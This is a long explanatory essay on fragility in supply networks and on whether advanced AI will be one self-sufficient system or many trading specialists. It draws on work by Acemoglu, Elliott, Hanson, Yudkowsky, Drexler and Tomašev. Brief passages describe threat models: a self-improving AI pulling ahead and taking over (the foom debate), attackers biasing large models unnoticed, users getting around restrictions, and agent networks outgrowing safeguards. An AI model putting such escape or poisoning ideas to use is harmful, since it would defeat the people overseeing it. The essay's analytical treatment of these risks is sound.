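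$$0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.00108$$

$$(1 - 0.00108)^{100} \approx 0.90$$

The product now fails about ten times as often as it would if the suppliers were independent. Almost all of these failures come from the shared cause, which contributes 0.001 to the sum, compared with 0.00008 from coincidence.

Adding a third supplier with the same weakness raises success only from 89.7 to 90.5 per cent, because the shared cause stops all three. With only two suppliers, halving the shared part of the failures raises success to about 94 per cent. After the first backup, differences between suppliers therefore matter more than their number. This is relevant to AI agents that run on the same base model. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, include fragility across the economy among the questions raised by using AI agents in production.

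### When shocks average out

Trade can also protect people from local misfortune. Suppose each of a hundred farms loses its harvest one year in ten, independently of the others. People on a self-sufficient farm go hungry in those years. But at least 80 of the hundred harvests succeed in more than 999 years out of 1,000, so if the farms pool or trade their grain, everyone can nearly always have at least 80 per cent of a full ration. The roads and merchants that allow farms to specialise also bring in food after a bad year.

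This insurance works because one farm's grain can replace another's. A miller cannot replace a baker, so a trade link between them passes one's failure on to the other instead of dividing the loss. The insurance also fails if a drought hits all the farms at once.

*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) showed that good and bad years in different sectors can fail to average out across an economy when sectors buy from one another. Many economists had expected them to average out, as they do across the hundred farms. If an economy had $n$ sectors with independent good and bad years, swings in total output should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A hundred equal sectors, each of which typically swings by 10 per cent, would then move the total by only about 1 per cent.

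Shocks to individual sectors fail to average out most clearly when one sector supplies all the rest. A bad year for that sector then hurts every other sector, however many sectors its customers are divided into. The averaging depends on how unequal the sectors are as suppliers, not on how many links the network has. If every sector buys equally from every other, shocks average out at the same rate as when no sector buys from any other. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the same holds for any network in which no supplier becomes too important as the number of sectors grows.

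In 1997 data on 474 American industries, a few supplied a disproportionate share of the inputs used by the rest. Others were important indirectly, because they supplied the suppliers. From this, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that swings in total output shrink more slowly than $1/n^{0.15}$ as the number of sectors, $n$, grows. Dividing the economy into a hundred times as many sectors would cut the swings tenfold under the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule, but by about half at most under their estimate. The estimate assumes that the same pattern would hold if the economy were divided much more finely than in the data.

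This kind of indirect link explains why Alan Mulally, the head of Ford, asked the US Senate in November 2008 to help General Motors and Chrysler, Ford's main rivals. The three companies shared many suppliers and dealers. He argued that if either rival collapsed, the damage to those suppliers would disrupt Ford's production within days, if not hours.

A later paper by Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, *The Network Origins of Large Economic Downturns*, extends the argument from ordinary fluctuations to deep recessions. Supply links can raise the chance of a deep recession from negligible to substantial. In the 2012 model, though, firms can partly replace a scarce input with others, so output falls gradually as supplies get worse, whereas in other models it collapses suddenly.

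### Networks that need each other

Power stations need a communications network to control them, and the communications network needs electricity. When much of Italy lost power in September 2003, failures in each of these systems caused more failures in the other. Sergey Buldyrev, Shlomo Havlin and colleagues modelled the problem in 2010 with two networks in which every node is paired with a node in the other network. A node works only if it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network and its partner also works.

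Suppose nodes in one network depend on partners in another, and some nodes in the first fail at random. Other nodes lose their connection to the main cluster and stop working. Their partners in the second network stop too, which cuts off more nodes there. The damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail or few are left. This is a cascade, a failure that spreads because other parts depended on the one that failed.

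A single random network whose nodes have four links on average keeps a main cluster until about 75 per cent of its nodes have failed, and the cluster shrinks gradually towards nothing. When two such networks are coupled, the limit falls to about 39 per cent, and at that point the cluster of nodes still working together collapses abruptly from around 31 per cent of all nodes to almost none. An observer who saw a third of the nodes fail and most of the rest keep working could easily conclude that the system could withstand many more failures.

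### A cliff in supply networks

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, found a similar drop in a model of firms that need custom inputs they cannot buy off the shelf, such as engines made for a particular aircraft. Each product requires $m$ such inputs, and a firm has $n$ possible suppliers for each. A link to a supplier works with probability $x$, and might fail because of a strike, a late shipment or a misunderstood specification. The firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working link to at least one supplier that can itself produce. Those suppliers face the same condition, and so on up the chain until the inputs are generic goods that anyone can buy.

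Let $r$ be the probability that a supplier can produce. A particular supplier then delivers with probability $xr$, since both the supplier and the link have to work. All $n$ suppliers of an input fail with probability $(1-xr)^n$, so the firm gets that input with probability $1-(1-xr)^n$. It needs all $m$ inputs. In a very long supply chain a firm is in the same position as its suppliers, so its own chance of producing must also be $r$:

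$$r = \left(1-(1-xr)^n\right)^m$$

For two inputs with two suppliers each, this becomes

$$r = \left(1-(1-xr)^2\right)^2 = x^2r^2(2-xr)^2$$

One solution is always $r=0$, where nobody produces because nobody can get supplies. To find the others, divide by $r$ and write $u$ for $xr$, the chance that one particular supplier delivers:

$$1 = x\,u(2-u)^2$$

The largest value that $u(2-u)^2$ can take for $u$ between 0 and 1 is $32/27$, at $u=2/3$. If $x$ is less than $27/32$, or about 0.84, the right-hand side can never reach 1, and the only solution left is zero. At exactly $27/32$, the share of firms able to produce is

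$$r = \frac{u}{x} = \frac{2/3}{27/32} = \frac{64}{81} \approx 0.79$$

So the share of working firms does not slide down towards zero. It falls to 79 per cent and then drops straight to nothing.

There is only a little warning before production collapses. When links work 90 per cent of the time, about 97 per cent of firms can produce. When reliability falls to 85 per cent, about 86 per cent of firms still can. If it falls by one more percentage point, production stops altogether.

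The drop is perfectly sharp only in infinitely long chains, but it is nearly as sharp in chains of ordinary length. The figures in the table come from applying the formula once for each layer of specialised production, starting from generic inputs that are always available.

| Layers of specialised suppliers | Firms able to produce if x = 0.9 | Firms able to produce if x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% |
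| 5 | 97% | 74% |
| 10 | 97% | 42% |
| 15 | 97% | 0.05% |

The losses at each layer soon stop growing with the stronger links, but with the weaker ones each layer is less reliable than the layer that supplies it, and the losses compound. Ten layers is a reasonable assumption. After Japan's 2011 earthquake, Toyota tried to map its supply network, and Elliott and colleagues cite a report that it had reached the tenth layer and 400,000 items without finishing.

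In the same equation, the edge depends on the number of essential inputs and the number of suppliers for each. With a third supplier for each input, the links need to work only about 65 per cent of the time instead of 84. With a third essential input and only two suppliers for each, they need to work more than 90 per cent of the time. A third supplier helps this much here because links fail independently. A shared cause of failure would remove much of the benefit, as it did in the example with 100 tasks.

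The cliff appears only when production is complex. If each firm needs just one specialised input, which it can get from either of two suppliers, production shrinks smoothly as links become less reliable and reaches zero only when they work half the time. The cliff also disappears if firms can switch freely between suppliers. If firms could look for suppliers after learning which of them were able to produce, and then placed two orders for each of two inputs, a firm would succeed about 95 per cent of the time at $x = 0.84$, where the long chain of fixed relationships has already collapsed. Inferior substitutes help less, because a firm that uses them makes an inferior product, and the loss of quality can spread to its customers as a stoppage can.

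### Why firms stay near the edge

A firm can strengthen its links by visiting suppliers, querying odd instructions or finding more suppliers. Elliott and colleagues showed that firms may not do enough of this to stay well clear of a collapse, even if each one acts sensibly.

A firm pays the whole cost of a stronger link but gets only part of the benefit. When it becomes more reliable, so do its customers and their customers, and it can't charge all of them for that. It can also rely on other firms' efforts, because if its suppliers are very dependable, one working link per input is nearly always enough and it saves money by letting its other links weaken. Profits per firm also fall as more competitors manage to produce, which further reduces the reward for being dependable when other firms are dependable too.

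How much firms invest in their links depends on how valuable the output is compared with the cost of maintaining them. If it is very valuable, firms invest enough to stay clear of the edge. If it is worth too little, they do not invest at all. For a range of values in between, they settle at the edge. If they were safely above it, each firm could save money by investing less in its links, so the links would gradually weaken. The decline would stop at the edge, because below it nobody could produce. Elliott and colleagues proved this for products with three or more inputs, and their numerical results suggest that it is also true for two.

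A planner who chose the strength of every link would never leave the network on the edge of collapse, because spending a little more there prevents an enormous loss. Individual firms cannot choose for the whole network, and even if they all expect a shock and would all prefer a binding agreement to spend more, each still gains by leaving the spending to others.

A network at the edge copes well with ordinary accidents. Most firms carry on even though many links are broken at any moment. But the network can collapse if all the links weaken slightly together, as might happen if credit became harder to get, the courts took longer to enforce contracts or a pandemic slowed every port. The damage also reaches products that are not themselves close to the edge, because if one product collapses, so does every product that needs it, directly or through other suppliers.

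All this is proved for a model and does not measure how close any actual economy is to collapse. The model also applies to stages of work inside one organisation if separate departments decide how much to spend on reliability, so common ownership alone does not remove the problem.

### Substitution and recovery

Real supply chains break in ways that resemble these models. In 1998 strikes at two General Motors parts plants shut down 100 other parts plants and then 26 assembly plants, and cut the company's earnings by an estimated $2.83 billion. In March 2000 a fire stopped production at a Philips semiconductor plant that supplied Ericsson. Ericsson lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business.

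Better evidence comes from natural disasters, because they hit well-run and badly run suppliers more or less alike. A 2016 study by Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, cited by Elliott and colleagues, found that a disaster at one supplier severely disrupted its customers' production. The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, which suggests that their parts were useless without the missing ones, since suppliers of substitutes would have gained business. Customers evidently held too little stock to avoid the disruption, although stock may have delayed it.

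Resilience is the ability of a whole system to keep working, or to recover, when parts of it fail. These firms had some resilience, but they recovered slowly. Barrot and Sauvagnat's evidence suggests that a firm needs several quarters to rearrange its supply relationships. A collapsed network could start up again in that time if firms invest in new links together. If each waits for the others, the loss could last much longer, because a link to a supplier that cannot produce is worthless. Elliott and colleagues mention the former Soviet Union as a possible example of a broad shock to supply relationships, citing evidence by Olivier Blanchard and Kremer on its move to a market economy.

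### Pairs of failures in Ecuador

Firms can often replace one supplier as long as others in the same industry keep working. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, studied what happens when those others stop too. They used value-added tax records from 2015 to reconstruct who bought from whom in Ecuador, a network of 86,385 firms and nearly 3.4 million links, and then simulated the effects of particular firms stopping production.

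In the simulation, a firm that loses an essential input has to cut production, which creates shortages for its customers and reduces orders to its other suppliers. The firm loses little of the input if the failed supplier had a small share of its industry's sales, since it can probably buy elsewhere. But the model calculates this share by dividing the failed supplier's sales by those of the firms still working. For example, one firm in an industry might sell 90 units, another 2, and the rest 8 in total. If the firm selling 2 units fails alone, a customer that relied on it entirely loses about 2 per cent of that input ($2/98$). If the largest firm is also out of action, the customer loses 25 per cent ($2/8$), although it never bought from that firm.

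Two failures together can therefore do far more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. In the worst case that Fialkowski and colleagues found, the losses from two firms failing separately added up to 0.36 per cent of national output, while the loss from both failing together was 94 per cent, 257 times as much. One was a small but essential supplier to a company whose failure could disrupt most of the economy. The other was a large firm in the same industry as the supplier, which was hard to replace without it.

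Size was a poor guide to which pairs of firms would do the most damage by failing together. In the network of firms connected with Ecuador's seafood trade, the joint failure of the largest and fifth-largest cargo handlers cut output by 35 per cent, more than five times the sum of their separate effects. The joint failure of the largest and second-largest cut it by only 6.7 per cent. In about half of the most destructive pairs in the national network, the two firms were in different industries, and their failures damaged a third industry that many others relied on.

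Such pairs are rare. The researchers drew two million pairs at random, and 2,836 of them, or 0.14 per cent, had an amplification of more than four. Most of those did little damage in absolute terms. On average, the joint failure of two firms was only 0.71 per cent worse than the sum of their separate failures. To find the destructive pairs, the researchers had to simulate the failure of hundreds of firms at once, then remove firms one at a time to see which mattered. After excluding 95 firms that were already dangerous alone, they found 30 pairs, out of some 3.7 billion possible pairs, that would each cut national output by more than 80 per cent.

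This rarity is reassuring when accidents strike firms at random. It is less reassuring when a war or natural disaster can stop many related firms at once, or when an attacker can work out which pair to choose. Neither the small firm in the worst pair nor its partner would have appeared on a list of the companies that matter most to the economy, because such lists are usually based on one failure at a time.

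The sizes of the losses are much less certain than the mechanism. In the same simulation, 64 firms could each halt more than 80 per cent of national output by failing alone, which seems hard to reconcile with how often real companies suffer fires, strikes and bankruptcies. The model has no stocks of goods or imports to fill a gap. Prices do not rise to direct scarce inputs to the firms that need them most, and customers do not find new suppliers. Fialkowski and colleagues accept that a cascade might take months, which would give firms time to adjust and make the estimated losses upper limits. They still expect some amplification if those adjustments can fail under enough strain.

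## Self-sufficient machine or many specialists: the AI debate, 1999 to 2025

Forecasts of advanced technology have often described a machine that makes everything it needs, which no supplier's failure can stop. Other forecasts have described AI as an economy of specialists that trade with one another. People have debated these two views since the late 1990s, and both have turned out partly wrong.

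### Dreams of autarky

In *Dreams of Autarky*, an essay first drafted in 1999, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) argued that futurists expect far more self-sufficiency than people will choose to build. He traced this habit to human evolution. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that supplied nearly all their own needs, and he suspected that futurists still pictured the future as a tribe of that sort. Hanson accepted that self-sufficient machines and colonies were physically possible, but he expected few people to want to give up trading. Small isolated groups keep getting more capable, he argued, but groups that trade also improve and stay far ahead.

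Hanson gave six examples, and four have gone roughly as he expected. Because launching anything into orbit costs so much, a space colony would have to make almost everything itself, and he noted that nobody was settling the sea floor or Antarctica, where that would be easier. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but on supplies from Earth. The engineer Eric Drexler had imagined a factory the size of a refrigerator that could make any ordinary product, including another such factory, from a few chemicals. Hanson answered that control over atoms would directly make only manufacturing equipment cheaper, which cost about 5 per cent of national income, and that the rest of the work would still need complete automation. Nobody has built such a factory, and today's most precise manufacturing, chipmaking, depends on specialised suppliers in many countries.

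The other two were digital credentials that would let people use a separate identity in each relationship, and private law that any two people could choose. Employers still ask applicants who they are, and states still run the criminal courts. These four results support Hanson's theory only weakly, because forecasts that nothing dramatic will happen soon usually come true, and each scheme faced other obstacles besides the advantages of trade.

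Hanson was wrong about how AI would develop. The software of 2001 was cheap to copy but worked only in the setting its makers had in mind, whereas people were expensive but adaptable, because each had broad common sense. Hanson saw little prospect of software soon being both cheap to copy and adaptable, except perhaps by copying a human mind into a computer. He thought software as a whole might become much smarter than people long before any single program could pass for a person in conversation, but large language models reversed that order. One network can now hold a convincing conversation, write programs, translate and answer medical questions.

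These models are generalists but not self-sufficient. A language model learns from text that millions of people wrote, and it runs on chips and electricity that other specialists supply. Hanson's essay treated having broad skills and being self-sufficient as nearly the same thing. He underestimated how many skills one program could have, but his point about supply chains is still correct.

### The 2008 debate

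Hanson's remaining example was a "local singularity", in which one small group improves its technology so quickly and with so little outside help that it overtakes the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this possibility in 2008. "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities as it improves itself.

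Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

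Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had done too little to improve the abilities of the people making them. He expected a much tighter feedback loop from a technology that "swallows its own supply chain". Someone given a modern computer in 1950 could not have used it to take over the world, because no factory of the time could have made another. The owner of a self-copying factory would not have this problem. If the same system also did its own research, an improvement that today takes years to reach the market could be in use within minutes, and would speed up the search for the next one.

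How much a project gains from such a lead depends on what share of its improvements it produces itself. Suppose a project produces 1 per cent of the improvements it uses and gets the rest from others. If it starts working 50 per cent faster, its supply of improvements rises by only half a per cent. If it produces all of them itself, the supply rises by 50 per cent, and the gain can compound. Yudkowsky acknowledged that enough trade would keep a local advantage from growing much, so the two argued over whether AIs could trade improvements at all.

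Yudkowsky thought AIs would find it hard to share knowledge and improvements. AI researchers in 2008 used many incompatible designs, and nobody could buy ready-made knowledge to plug into a new system. Even two copies of the same program would store what they knew about apples in different forms if they had learned it separately. An AI could therefore change its own code more easily than it could sell the change to another. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with many designs and then settle on a few. Early cars, for example, ran on steam as well as petrol. He expected that once AI developers shared standards, groups that pooled their improvements would beat loners who started from scratch.

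They also disagreed about whether narrow AI workers could exist. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson imagined many AIs that each matched people in one field. Yudkowsky compared that to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. He argued that human skill at biological research, for example, draws on abilities that serve many other purposes, so a machine that could replace a biologist could probably learn other jobs too.

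In an exchange about transport, Hanson suggested that automated factories might each specialise and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that ordinary computers did their own calculations rather than sending the hard ones to distant specialised processors, even though sending information was already extremely cheap. He was right to warn that cheap transport does not produce specialists by itself, but his example is now out of date, because people who use AI services send their requests to remote data centres full of chips designed for that kind of work.

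Yudkowsky's last reply was that trade among AIs would not protect people. According to the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed in the nineteenth century, even someone who is worse at every task can gain from trade by doing what they are least bad at. But this assumes that trading with them takes little effort. If an AI thought thousands of times faster than a person, explaining a job and checking the result could take more effort than the work was worth. People would then be left out of trade, like a country in which nobody could invest.

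*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the debate, scored the predictions that events had tested. It judged Yudkowsky right that AI would come before computer copies of human brains, and right to dismiss Cyc, a huge hand-written database of common sense that Hanson had thought promising. Hanson did better on the importance of computing power, which Yudkowsky had rated well below clever algorithms, and on whether AI systems could share improvements. Most developers have converged on one design, the transformer, so an improvement made for language often helps with images or speech as well.

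On narrow workers, though, the evidence from language models favours Yudkowsky, because those that do professional work well can usually do many other kinds of work too. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. Language models came much closer to that than he expected, but they were trained on human writing, and he had insisted that AI would have to inherit a great deal of human knowledge.

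Hanson was right about sharing, but this also weakens part of his case. No project can get far ahead of the others if improvements spread easily, but if skills spread just as easily, AIs have less reason to specialise and trade, because each can acquire what the others know.

### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler, whose self-sufficient factories Hanson had criticised, later proposed a future for AI that resembles Hanson's. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers could reach very advanced AI without building an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent that can do everything. They could instead build a growing collection of systems that each provide a service, such as translation or aircraft design. He called the result comprehensive AI services.

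The collection becomes general because some of its services create new ones. Drexler's slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), state that "Automated service development is general intelligence". When a customer asks for something that no existing system can do, one service interprets the request and asks for clarification, and others suggest designs, then build, test and monitor the new system. The finished system, such as a translator or engineer, does not need to be able to develop AI itself.

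Drexler pictured all possible tasks as a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile covering part of it. A gap between tiles contains tasks for which nobody has built a service yet. Software can match tasks to services in a similar way, by representing each task and service as a long list of numbers and sending the task to the service whose numbers are nearest.

His case for specialisation began with the structure of knowledge. Organic chemistry and financial management share little, so different people can learn them at the same time, and he expected the same of machines. Merging the daily work of chemists and accountants would bring little benefit even to a mind without human limits. He also cited a 2017 translation system in which a managing component passed fragments of sentences to a few small networks chosen from thousands. The small networks started out alike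 but specialised in different features of language during training, and the arrangement allowed models with up to a thousand times the capacity.

That system, known as a mixture of experts, shows that specialising can save computation. But its parts were trained together and worked only as one model, so it does not show that the specialists will be separate agents.

In January 2019, Drexler wrote that for AI systems "Generality is a challenge, not a default", and found it hard to imagine one system generalising across the whole range of human knowledge. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, the following month. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) admitted that he'd had no idea how strong and general such models could become.

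### What large models showed

As developers made language models larger and trained them on more kinds of text, a single large model outperformed many small specialised ones across a wide range of tasks. One reason is that different jobs draw on much of the same knowledge. A lawyer, a travel agent and a tutor all need ordinary language, arithmetic and everyday facts.

Suppose 100 jobs each require the same 90 units of knowledge, plus one unit unique to that job.

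| Arrangement | Units to learn in total | Units each working model carries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 specialists trained separately | 9,100 | 91 |
| One generalist | 190 | 190 |
| One base model with 100 small additions | 190 | 91 |

The separate specialists waste almost all their training learning the same core 100 times. The generalist avoids this but carries 99 units it does not need for the current job. The third arrangement avoids both problems.

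Statistics provides another argument for learning many things together, which El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, discussed before arguing for the other side. Suppose someone wants to estimate $k$ unrelated quantities and has one reading of each, $x_1$ to $x_k$, with random errors of variance 1. Taking every reading at face value gives an expected total squared error of $k$. The statistician Charles Stein showed that if there are at least three quantities, a method that uses all the readings together always does better. A standard version shrinks each reading towards zero:

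$$\hat{x}_i = \left(1 - \frac{k-2}{x_1^2 + \dots + x_k^2}\right) x_i$$

If the true values are all zero, the expected total error is 2 however many quantities there are, so with 100 quantities it falls from 100 to 2. The further the true values are from zero, the smaller the gain. The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate of one unusual quantity can get worse while the rest improve. A developer who cares about a single unusual task may therefore still prefer to learn it separately.

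Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had long thought that AI would specialise through many small models. In *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* (2023), he wrote that results with large models had led him to expect many customised versions of a few large ones instead, because complex work in unrestricted settings requires the common sense that only a large base model acquires. He still expected small models to win out on narrow tasks that need no general knowledge, perhaps with a large model as a backup when they fail.

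A developer can customise a large model cheaply with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original model alone and learns a small correction to add to it. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of numbers, the customised version uses

$$W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow table and $A$ a short, wide one. A table of 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A correction in which $B$ is eight columns wide and $A$ eight rows high has 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. People can also add several corrections to one model. Millidge pointed to CivitAI, a website where users download and mix corrections for image generators, and reported that the mixtures mostly behave as one would expect.

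This is the third arrangement in the table, and it resembles a body, in which cells with the same genes do different work. Millidge's explanation of why it would spread has held up less well. He expected training runs to soon become too expensive to keep growing, which would shift effort from scale to specialisation. But companies have kept spending more on large general models while also customising them.

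### Why trade if you can copy?

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, by Gietelink Oldenziel, bases an objection to AI specialisation on the fact that a customised model is still only a set of numbers, which anyone who has the file can copy. The essay responds to Sébastien Krier of Google DeepMind, who had written that most innovation comes from cooperation and markets and that a single genius model would run into limits of cost and memory.

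Gietelink Oldenziel argues that people trade because they cannot share what is in their heads. Learning is slow, teaching loses much of what the teacher knows, and a person busy with law cannot practise medicine at the same time. An AI that had mastered contract law could pass the relevant numbers to another, which would have the skill almost at once. Different AIs might even merge into one that was nearly as good at each task as the best of them. Gietelink Oldenziel asks why such AIs would "remain separate enough to need trade", since a system that could inspect all its own parts would have no use for prices or contracts.

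It also draws on experience. The same few leading models were best at almost every task that AI did well, and each new generation absorbed whatever advantage specialised products had gained. Gietelink Oldenziel saw this as another example of AI researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human expertise.

Becker and Murphy's model explains specialisation by the gain from learning, which disappears if AIs can copy skills effortlessly. The replies to the objection therefore depend on other reasons to specialise.

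One reply is that computing power is limited. A copy busy with a legal case cannot also treat a patient, so a second job needs a second copy. This is a reason to have many agents, but they could all be identical. Limited computing power favours specialists only if a narrower model costs less to run.

Drexler's figures from 2025 suggest that it does. A larger model needs more calculation for every word it reads and also has to read more text, so the cost of training rises roughly with the square of its size. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would then buy any of the following:

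| Size of each model | Number of models | Parameters in total | Cost of running each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 1 | 500 billion | 1 |
| 50 billion | 100 | 5 trillion | 1/10 |
| 5 billion | 10,000 | 50 trillion | 1/100 |

Together, the smaller models could hold 10 to 100 times as much information, and each would do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar.

The training figures depend on small models being trained on much less text than large ones. If every model were trained on as much text as the largest, the same budget would buy only 10 models of 50 billion parameters or 100 of 5 billion. Either way, their combined size would be 500 billion parameters, so using smaller models would no longer add capacity. Developers have moved towards training small models on more text, because this makes them better and no more expensive to run. Qwen3-8B, one of Drexler's examples of a strong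 small model, belongs to a family that Alibaba trained on about 36 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Under a common rule for getting the most from a training budget, about 20 tokens per parameter, a model of its size would have been trained on 160 billion.

Drexler's argument about running costs fits actual prices better. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million input tokens for the full model and 5 cents for the smallest version, a 25-fold difference. Such prices encourage customers to send easy work to small models. But the smallest version was also a generalist, so the price difference is little evidence about whether a small model should be limited to one subject, such as cardiology.

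Small specialist models remain common where a task needs little general knowledge. Drexler noted that the strongest models for vision and speech recognition had at most about 2 billion parameters, and those for controlling robots about 0.1 billion. For language work, he thought that general models had won at first because raising money was easier than bringing AI developers together with medical or engineering experts. He expected AI assistants to remove that obstacle by helping experts build their own models. Large models would then specialise in understanding a problem and directing other models.

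His example was Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. It shows that a generalist can coordinate many narrow resources. But most of those resources are ordinary software and data, so Biomni is closer to a skilled worker with a well-stocked laboratory than to a market of AI specialists.

### Context, secrets and interference

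Several commenters on Gietelink Oldenziel's essay argued that a general model becomes useful only when someone gives it the background to a task, which in effect makes it a specialist. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If serving one client requires 50,000 tokens of files, an agent that kept the files of 100 clients in view would have to hold 5 million tokens, and its operator would pay to process material irrelevant to most requests. Using a separate agent for each client avoids that cost.

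Gietelink Oldenziel answered that one model could switch between sets of files as needed, and that most jobs involve little local knowledge. People become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and part of what they learn is general professional skill, which an AI would already have. One commenter thought the question was whether the number of important contexts would grow as fast as models' capacity to absorb them, and guessed that it would.

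Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by "specialist". The underlying model stays general, while each running copy specialises for as long as it works on one set of files. This specialisation is shallow, because another copy can take over a client as soon as it has the files, whereas a new surgeon needs years of training. Losing one agent should therefore do little lasting harm if the files survive.

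Some information cannot move freely. A company will not give its plans to a competitor, and a hospital may not be allowed to hand over its patients' records. Agents with different private information have a reason to exchange answers even if their skills are identical. This reason would weaken if one owner controlled all the information, so it depends on law and competition as well as technology.

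Copying skills may also become harder as models start to learn on the job. Averaging the numbers in two models can combine their abilities if both began as the same model. But one commenter suggested that if each copy kept changing through its own experience, the copies could drift apart until a skill from one no longer worked in another. Training a model on a new skill can also damage an old one, because a neural network stores many skills in the same numbers. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Gietelink Oldenziel expected progress in continual learning to solve it. If it does not, keeping separate versions of a model for different skills would protect each skill from the others.

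Importing another AI's skill also requires trust. A commenter compared it to adding someone else's code to a program, since the code takes work to integrate and may hide something harmful. Buying only the result is less risky, although the buyer still has to check it.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues made security central to their case for specialised AI. They noted that the usual complaints about narrow work, such as boredom and loss of purpose, do not apply to algorithms. They added that the statistical argument for generality leaves out the cost of computing and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. A general model learns from so much varied data that private or malicious material is hard to find. More parameters make it easier for an attacker to bias the model unnoticed, and longer inputs give users more ways to get around its restrictions.

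Specialised modules are also easier to examine. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cited SHA-256, a small program that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only one thing, experts have been able to study it for decades, and much other software now relies on it. They also recommended giving each module only the access it needs and using interchangeable versions from different makers, which would reduce the risk of common-cause failure.

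Developers follow this advice only in part. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system specialised if it offers outsiders few services, whatever is inside it, so a translation service built on an enormous general model qualifies. Many commercial products are specialised in this sense. But a product that customises a large model inherits nearly all of its parameters, and probably most of its weaknesses. The security argument applies best to small models trained separately on carefully chosen data, which are the least common choice for language work. Developers also go against the advice to deny a working model access to the internet or a computer's files. Coding agents routinely have both, because they could do much less without them.

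### Patchwork AGI

Krier also co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) with four other researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper turns the case for many agents into a hypothesis about how general AI might arrive. It defines AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents with complementary skills, each less than general.

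Their example is a financial report. One agent plans the work and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results. None of them could have produced the report alone. Such agents can differ because of their training, the tools they can use, or the software around the model. That software guides the model through a particular kind of work and often makes it worse at other kinds.

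Tomašev and colleagues also give an economic reason. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so customers choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market of specialised agents develops to serve them. They add that specialists might still cost slightly less even if general models became much cheaper.

A slight saving may not justify delegating a task, because delegation also has costs. Suppose a general agent can do a task for 10 cents and a specialist can do it for 1 cent. Delegating saves money if the transaction costs of finding the specialist, explaining the task and checking the result total less than 9 cents. If both prices then fall tenfold, the saving before transaction costs is only 0.9 cents, so a transaction cost of 5 cents, which was acceptable before, now exceeds it. As AI gets cheaper, agents will therefore keep trading only if transaction costs fall about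 as fast, or if the specialist can do something that the generalist cannot.

Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect the timing of a patchwork AGI to depend on transaction costs. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and general ability will come later. If shared standards bring the cost close to zero, companies might adopt agents so quickly that the network outgrows its safeguards. Past technologies such as electricity spread slowly at first because firms had to reorganise before they saw much benefit, and AI agents could do the same.

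Tomašev and colleagues single out two protocols, which are common rules for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives a model a standard way to reach outside tools and data. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents describe what they can do and pass tasks to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as more skilled individual agents. But the two protocols can have opposite effects on specialisation, as Coase noticed with the telephone. Agent2Agent makes it easier to hire another agent, whereas the Model Context Protocol can make hiring unnecessary by giving a general agent the tools that a specialist would have used.

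AI agents also have advantages over people in coordinating. They can exchange large amounts of information quickly, and one coordinator could deal with every member of a group without layers of managers in between. Tomašev and colleagues expect fewer conflicts between the aims of agents copied from one base model, although copies with different instructions may still have different aims.

The hypothesis assumes that single agents will remain limited for some time, but the evidence for that has quickly become outdated. Tomašev and colleagues cite measurements from 2025 in which most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The leading agents of late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If individual agents keep broadening at this rate, a network might become general only shortly before its best member does, or no earlier.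 Even then, no single agent would have everyone's private data or unlimited computing power, so a network could still do things that its best member could not.

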